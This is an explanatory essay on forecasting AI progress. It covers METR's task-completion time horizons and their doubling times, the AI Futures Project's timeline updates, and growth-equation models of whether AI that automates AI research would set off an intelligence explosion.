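The AI evaluator METR compares AI with people doing the same work rather than with the brain. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. These people start without knowing the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project would need less time. The AI then makes six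 attempts at every task. Its working time does not count towards the horizon, and it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. For 80% success, (t/h)ᵏ has to equal one quarter, so with k = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap. With k = 0.5, the 80% horizon is only a sixteenth of the 50% one.

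The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The length of the interval depends on where the line starts and which tasks are in the set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and compared the results from the two sets.

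| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days (old scores kept for models before 2023) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times that forecasters quote most often, seven months and four months, come from this work. Part of the apparent acceleration since 2023 came from re-estimating existing models on new tasks. This cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper.

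### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

The wait for a longer horizon H is therefore d × log₂(H/h₀). In May 2026 METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours, a full working day, is 2.58 times as long, or 1.37 doublings. Counting from May, AI would reach eight hours in 9.6 months (late February 2027) if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in 5.5 months (October 2026) if it doubles every four. Both dates should be a little earlier, because the trend is based on models' release dates and METR publishes its measurements afterwards.

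The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, asked in that same month, expected eight hours at 80% success in 2030.

AI has probably beaten even the earlier date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, which analysts can use to estimate a horizon for models that METR has not tested. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), cites one such estimate, which puts the best 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours. The four-month rate predicts about six hours by then. However, the 26.7 hours is inferred from other tests, and Naam cites it because he thinks it is wildly misleading about real work.

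Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience forecasting the 50% horizon. In January 2026 the best measured figure was about five hours. She extended the trend, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By March she thought her forecast for December was much too conservative.

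### When the models outgrow the tasks

The estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate the task length at which an AI fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the AI fails, and it has few left. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Since May, METR has warned that its task set cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

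The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by varying the treatment of the human times in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons changed much more. If the measured times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

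An error by that factor of 2.3 would shift forecast dates by only about five months, because it equals 1.2 doublings at the four-month rate. An error that grows with task length would shift the dates more, because it would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR's more capable testers did the harder tasks.

METR has since made its tests harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest measurements of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

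### Whether the curve keeps its shape

An exponential curve fits METR's original data very well, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's conclusion from this, and notes that METR's main paper compared the exponential only with a straight line and a hyperbola. That comparison leaves out the obvious alternative, an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off.

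METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish a forecast from an S-curve, but also a reason for caution about extending the exponential, since no one could detect a ceiling a few doublings ahead from the same data.

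Each doubling of task length may not be an equal step in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises about as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

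Leading models crossed the easy stretch between early 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be due more to the tasks than to the models. But growth did not slow afterwards, as it should have if the tasks were the whole explanation. A year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, a doubling every three to four months. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling every five months.

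*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the fast trend to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training rewards success. AI companies increased their spending on this from a small base. Once it takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as those budgets, so the essay forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no general slowdown yet, but the forecast extends to 2027.

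### Test tasks and ordinary work

The most damaging objection, which METR itself raises, is that its tasks are unlike most jobs. Real work depends on conversations, half-remembered decisions and other people, and often no program can score the result. The AI agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer. Time horizons grew exponentially in those fields too, but from very different starting points, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

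Even within software, the 50% horizon varies widely by type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that it is about 20 times longer than METR's on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the paper estimates that it is two or three times shorter than METR's, and the gap did not seem to be growing quickly.

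Naam estimates a far larger gap by comparing the horizons that benchmark scores imply with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The benchmark horizon of September's best models is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

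Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of success rate. Suppose 19% of real requests fail whatever their length, because the instructions are incomplete or the task is impossible. An AI then has to succeed on almost 99% of the other requests to reach 80% overall. On the fitted curve with k = 1, this makes the 80% horizon twenty times shorter but shortens the 50% horizon by less than 40%. Redwood Research used 50% and Naam used 80%, so both could be right about the same workplace. Naam answers several objections, including the one about impossible tasks. Such tasks could account for a large gap, but a constant share of them would not make the gap widen, so his evidence of slow growth needs another explanation.

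If AI companies' real horizon is 133 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, it is seven doublings behind. That adds 28 months to a forecast if the horizon doubles every four months, and about four years if it doubles every seven months. The delay is longer if performance on real work is also improving more slowly.

Two other tests support Naam's general point. Epoch AI, which compiles the ECI, gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them, including the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing good experiments is a large part of AI research, so this weakness matters more for an intelligence explosion than slow progress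 in most other kinds of work would.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project combines the computing trend with the time horizon. Its model tracks effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Training computation follows expected investment. Software improves through research, which depends on the number of human researchers, the computing power available for experiments and the help AI gives with coding. As AI takes over more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. After coding, AI in the model takes over "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, which leads to the superhuman AI researcher.

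The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires, which the first version derived from METR's trend. This meant choosing the horizon at which a company could do without its software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, originally chose an 80% horizon of three years. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

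A simplified calculation shows how much such choices matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings from the task length of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach a one-year task length in mid-2029. Requiring three working years instead would add only six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI would reach one year in mid-2028, a year sooner. This acceleration cannot continue forever, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into forty months. Forecasters disagree strongly about how much the doublings will speed up, and the data so far do not settle the question.

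In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Besides the lower requirement, the main reason was that both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

By August the AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in the time horizon, because it was unsure which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to set the threshold, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which it came to prefer. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those assumptions, the excess would grow from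 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. An earlier METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 if it starts from 4.

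Better measurements would therefore help more than a better formula. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This measures how much one model improved on another at one kind of task, but not how much either helps compared with having no AI.

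In August, Kokotajlo found it reassuring that the horizon, revenue and uplift methods all gave him about the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been unconsciously biased towards the answers they already believed.

### The forecast of November 2026

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

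METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Its August model, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

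Five days later the project published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the project's definition of AGI, before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was then the earliest of theirs, had given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

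They reached the new dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
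| Run the full model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them depend on what Anthropic has reported about itself or shown to METR. The full model gives the earliest date and is the least trustworthy. It had just failed, and its forecasters corrected it by keeping only the few runs that happened to match the new figure. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

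The repair also treats 1.7 as a measurement, although it comes from the middle of a wide range. If Anthropic's total acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of it, the speed-up from AI would be only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They thought such errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions, but they called their explanation of the model's failure highly preliminary. Outsiders can check little of the underlying evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

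The dates also assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. A government that wants to know what will happen needs to estimate the chance of such a slowdown itself. If the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall probability is 45%. Lifland and colleagues are calling for a pause, or at least a much slower pace. If they get one, the milestone will not arrive in 2027, and their forecast will go untested because its assumption did not hold.

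The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, then changed his mind about what follows from them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments probably explains part of its acceleration. That growth depends on buying more chips and does not reinforce itself as automated research might. He also points out that METR studied only AI research, and evidence that AI speeds up that work does not show that a superhuman AI researcher would soon surpass experts in every other field, where progress may depend on data that people still have to collect.

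## Whether AI that does AI research would cause an explosion

Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much automated research would speed up further research. Economists study this kind of feedback with a simple growth equation. Whether progress slows down, stays steady or keeps accelerating depends on one number in the equation, and current estimates of that number are consistent with all three outcomes.

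### The growth equation and its three cases

Let A measure the quality of AI software, scaled so that A = 1 today. Software with A = 2 gets twice as much work out of the same chips. Now suppose that AI does all AI research. Better software then amounts to a larger research workforce, which improves the software further. The simplest equation for this loop is

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

where c is a constant and e is the number that matters (it has nothing to do with the base of natural logarithms). Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^e. Since A is 1 today, c equals today's growth rate, g, and the growth rate at any later time is gA^e.

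If e is below zero, the growth rate falls as the software improves. With e = −0.5, for example, it halves every time A quadruples. If e is zero, the growth rate stays at g and A grows exponentially. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with A, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

To find out when A reaches a given level, rewrite the equation as dA/A^(1+e) = g dt and integrate from today. For any e other than zero, this gives

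A^(−e) = 1 − egt

When e is positive, the right-hand side falls to zero at

T = 1/(eg)

and A^(−e) can be zero only if A is infinite. The table shows A for four values of e when g is 1 per year, a pace that would multiply A by 2.7 each year if it stayed constant.

| Years from now | e = −0.5 | e = 0 | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 13 |
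| 4 | 9 | 55 | 87 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,000 | 1 million | already infinite |
| A becomes infinite | never | never | after 20 years | after 5 years |

After one year, steady growth and growth with e = 0.05 differ by about 3%, too little for any existing measure of software quality to detect.

Software cannot improve infinitely, so the equation must stop working by date T. A more useful question is how much progress speeds up before then. The growth rate reaches ten times today's when A^e = 10, which takes a 100,000-fold improvement in software if e = 0.2 and a 10²⁰-fold improvement if e = 0.05. Software may well reach a physical limit long before improving that much, so a slightly positive e might never produce anything people would recognise as an explosion.

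### What e measures and how economists estimate it

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive e from two opposing effects. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, with each doubling of E multiplying the pace by 2^λ. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate a fixed workforce can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

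Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. Replacing E with A gives an exponent of 1 + λ − β, so e = λ − β. Economists usually report the ratio r = λ/β instead and call it the returns to research effort. Since e = β(r − 1), r is above 1 exactly when e is above zero.

Nobody can observe r directly. But if software quality and the research workforce both grow at steady rates, then under the equation, r equals software's growth rate divided by the workforce's. If software quality doubles every 12 months and the workforce every 18, r is 1.5.

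Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and counted the people publishing papers in each as its workforce. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are much wider. One runs from 0.727 to 2.094, another from about 0.38 to 2.71, and the last from about 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1.

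The central estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e is 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, their figure for recent gains from software alone, so the next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. After nine doublings, about 17 months after AI starts doing all the research, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

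The 90% interval for r runs from 0.727 to 2.094. With the same β and starting pace, the lowest value would make the growth rate halve within two years of full automation, while the highest would make A infinite in six months.

The central estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the research staff multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, although larger teams normally duplicate work and get in each other's way. A likely explanation is that computing power grew alongside the workforce in the historical data, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues warn about this bias. The transformer, for example, which is the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when developers train with a lot of computation. If half of the measured effect of labour really came from chips, λ would be 0.70 and r would be 0.69, so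 progress on a fixed stock of chips would fade.

Other errors make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to more researchers, but a million mediocre researchers may never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns from making AI cheaper to run from the returns from making it more capable. Its condition for an explosion is that a quantity called the binding returns exceeds 1. Existing estimates of r measure software only by the computation needed for training, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for the computation needed to run a finished model.

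Economists have tested the equation only against growth of a few percent a year, but here it is used to describe a field that doubles in months.

### Why the expected wait is infinite

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single date T with a probability for each date. In its model, improvements arrive at random, at an average rate that rises with A when e is positive. Chance can't prevent an explosion that the smooth equation predicts in this model, because an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise.

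Chance makes the date vary, and how much depends on whether progress comes as many small improvements or a few large ones. The table uses the central values from Chan and colleagues, for which the smooth equation gives T = 16.65 months.

| Size of each improvement | Average wait | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | practically zero |
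| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

These numbers illustrate Li and colleagues' theorems and are not forecasts. In the model, every improvement is positive and independent of the others. This leaves out many kinds of bad luck that could stop an explosion, such as a war that destroys chip factories or a research direction that turns out to be a dead end for the whole field.

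Uncertainty about r can make the average wait infinite, even for someone who is sure that e is positive. This happens if e might be very close to zero, because the wait, T = 1/(eg), grows without limit as e shrinks. Suppose g is 1 per year and e is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The median wait is then five years, but there is a 5% chance that the wait exceeds 50 years and a 0.5% chance that it exceeds 500. Waits of 10 to 100 years add about 5.8 years to the average. Waits of 100 to 1,000 years are a tenth as likely and ten times as long, so they add another 5.8 years. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, so the average is infinite.

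Li and colleagues also worked this out for a distribution of r that matches the interval from 0.727 to 2.094. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for an explosion after full automation is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. The expected date is infinite even though an explosion within two years is more likely than not if r exceeds 1, so medians and percentiles are the only useful summaries here.

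The forecast also does not become relatively more precise as the explosion approaches. If each improvement doubles A, there is a 90% probability that the remaining wait is between about 2.1 and 7.1 times the current expected doubling time, however far the process has gone. Li and colleagues calculate that a response needing twelve months of preparation would have a 95% chance of being ready only if preparation began while doublings still took at least 5.6 months. Software already doubles every 4.5 months in their calibration, so under these assumptions preparation would have to begin before AI took over all the research.

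### Ideas get harder to find

In computer hardware, farming and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. The growth equation already includes this through β, so an explosion would depend on whether an automated workforce grew fast enough to compensate.

The AI research workforce would be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests, AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the number of tokens per researcher is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than current models. At today's pace of efficiency gains, the workforce would then grow another hundredfold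 within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

If a workforce of 20 million doesn't have enough different experiments to run, most of its members will repeat each other's work. λ is then small, and the size of the workforce matters much less than it seems to.

### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and better software does not create more chips. If experiments are the limiting step, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips to become available.

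The outcome depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose labour and chips start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. With σ = 2, a common formula for combining the two gives about 30 times as much research effort. With σ = 0.5 it gives 1.98 times as much, and even unlimited labour could only double research effort.

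Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends on whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labor, is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion driven by software alone looks possible. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without any automation, which has not happened.

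Researchers can save computing power by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating the results to large ones. But an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem, because it increases the effective size of experiments and training runs by the same factor. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on whether experiments have to grow this way mixed, which seems fair. This is the most serious objection because, if it is correct, it rules out the explosion however capable the automated researchers become.

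### Steps that take time or resist automation

Even with unlimited chips, some work has to happen in sequence. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and its successor can't benefit from the model until that training is finished. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) discusses how the time between rounds of improvement affects an explosion.

Li and colleagues proved that any fixed delay, however short, prevents a mathematical singularity in their version of the model, because A never becomes infinite. Growth can still be explosive, however. With a three-month delay and r = 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every six months. At that rate, software that was 100 times better than today's would be 10,000 times better after six months and 100 million times better after a year.

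Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but that model includes progress in hardware as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks people will still have to do.

Training data may run short too, because text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. But in mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material and check the results by computer, and much of AI research works the same way. Biology depends more on slow experiments, which supports Tadepalli's doubt that AI would soon surpass experts in every field.

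A company or government could also slow the loop by moving automated researchers to other work, such as safety. In the equation, always diverting half of them delays the point where growth becomes infinite from about 17 months to 44, but doesn't prevent it. To turn the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, the diverted share would have to rise as AI improved, to 47% when software is ten times better than today and 85% when it is a thousand times better.

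### Walsh and Modis on growth that levels off

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expects machines to surpass people in many ways but doubts that this will start a runaway process. One of his arguments is that human intelligence is not a special threshold, so nothing special should happen when machines pass it. The growth equation does not need such a threshold. The feedback loop is complete when AI can do all of AI research, which could happen while its ability in other fields is above or below that of humans.

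Walsh also points out that being good at a task differs from being good at improving one's ability to do it. This was a strong objection to Good's quick inference from general intelligence to skill in designing machines. It is weaker now that companies train and test AI directly on AI research.

His argument from computational complexity has held up better. For some problems, each extra element doubles the work, so a millionfold increase in computing power lets a computer handle only 20 more elements. An explosion in A would barely help with such problems. But researchers seldom need perfect solutions to the hardest cases, and good approximations are often enough.

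In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis argued that growth in nature follows an S-curve, so the exponential growth in Kurzweil's forecasts could not last. Kurzweil answered that technology moves to a new curve when an old one flattens, as computers did when they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors.

A 1960 forecast of world population is a good example for Modis's argument. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the growth equation with e = 1 to two thousand years of population data and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within a decade, and when the date passed last month, about eight billion people were alive.

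Modis is surely right that software will level off too, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. They disagree about how much software can improve before then. With e = 0.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after software has improved about 370-fold, which would take a little over three years at today's pace. The ceiling would prevent that speed-up only if it were within a few years of ordinary progress, and S-curves in general provide no evidence that it is so close. A somewhat higher ceiling would allow an explosion but keep it short.

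### What companies observed in late 2026

Sarma and colleagues think that AI's effect on AI research is the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and that AI companies are best placed to track it. Three of the most important recent reports come from inside Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and they appear to conflict.

The most detailed estimate is that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. METR based it mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores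 were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it is narrower than AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This does not settle Tadepalli's objection, which was about the computing power used for experiments.

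METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but this claim is harder to judge because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

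Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI did double the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' labour by much more. Capabilities depend on training computation as well as software, so doubling their pace would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out faster, so she settles on about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

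Another figure makes a tenfold speed-up look high. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If total output had risen tenfold, people working with AI would still be producing the other 74%, which is more than seven times what they produced without it. That is possible, and the share has probably risen since August, but staff may be overestimating how much AI helps them.

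Google DeepMind reported the opposite result in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

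A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the two are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs a growing workforce just to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying much of that growth without any visible acceleration. The situation may also have changed since the trend was measured.

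Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for training, less than outsiders had usually estimated. This supports the idea that software alone can improve AI a great deal. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If finding better algorithms takes a great many chips, the two claims are consistent and experiments remain a bottleneck.

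### Why this evidence does not locate r

These reports describe a period in which AI is taking over a growing share of the research, while r determines what happens after AI has taken over all of it. Automation can speed up progress even when r is below 1, because each newly automated task adds to the effective workforce. Once no tasks are left to automate, that source of growth ends, and with r below 1 progress would begin to slow. The acceleration Anthropic reports therefore doesn't mean an explosion will follow. r could also be well above 1 despite DeepMind's steady trend, because people still contribute to 88% of code changes and so AI is not yet doing all the research.

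Suppose that software used to improve sixfold a year, about the rate that Chan and colleagues assume, and that it has improved at twice that pace (36-fold) for the past year. It is then six times better than it would have been on the old trend. If β is 1, further progress is also six times harder than it would have been. By this rough calculation, AI must be multiplying the output of research labour by 2 × 6 = 12 to keep up the double pace.

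We can calculate r from that only if we know how much AI speeds up the researchers. If it makes them 12 times as fast, λ and r are both 1, which is the dividing line. If the true speed-up is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April, r is about 1.8 and an explosion would be rapid. If it is 30, r is about 0.7 and progress would fade. A smaller speed-up today implies stronger feedback later, because it means each bit of extra labour achieves more.

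The calculation also assumes that METR's estimate applies to software and that the computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that it grew faster, part of the gain came from the extra computing power, and r is lower.

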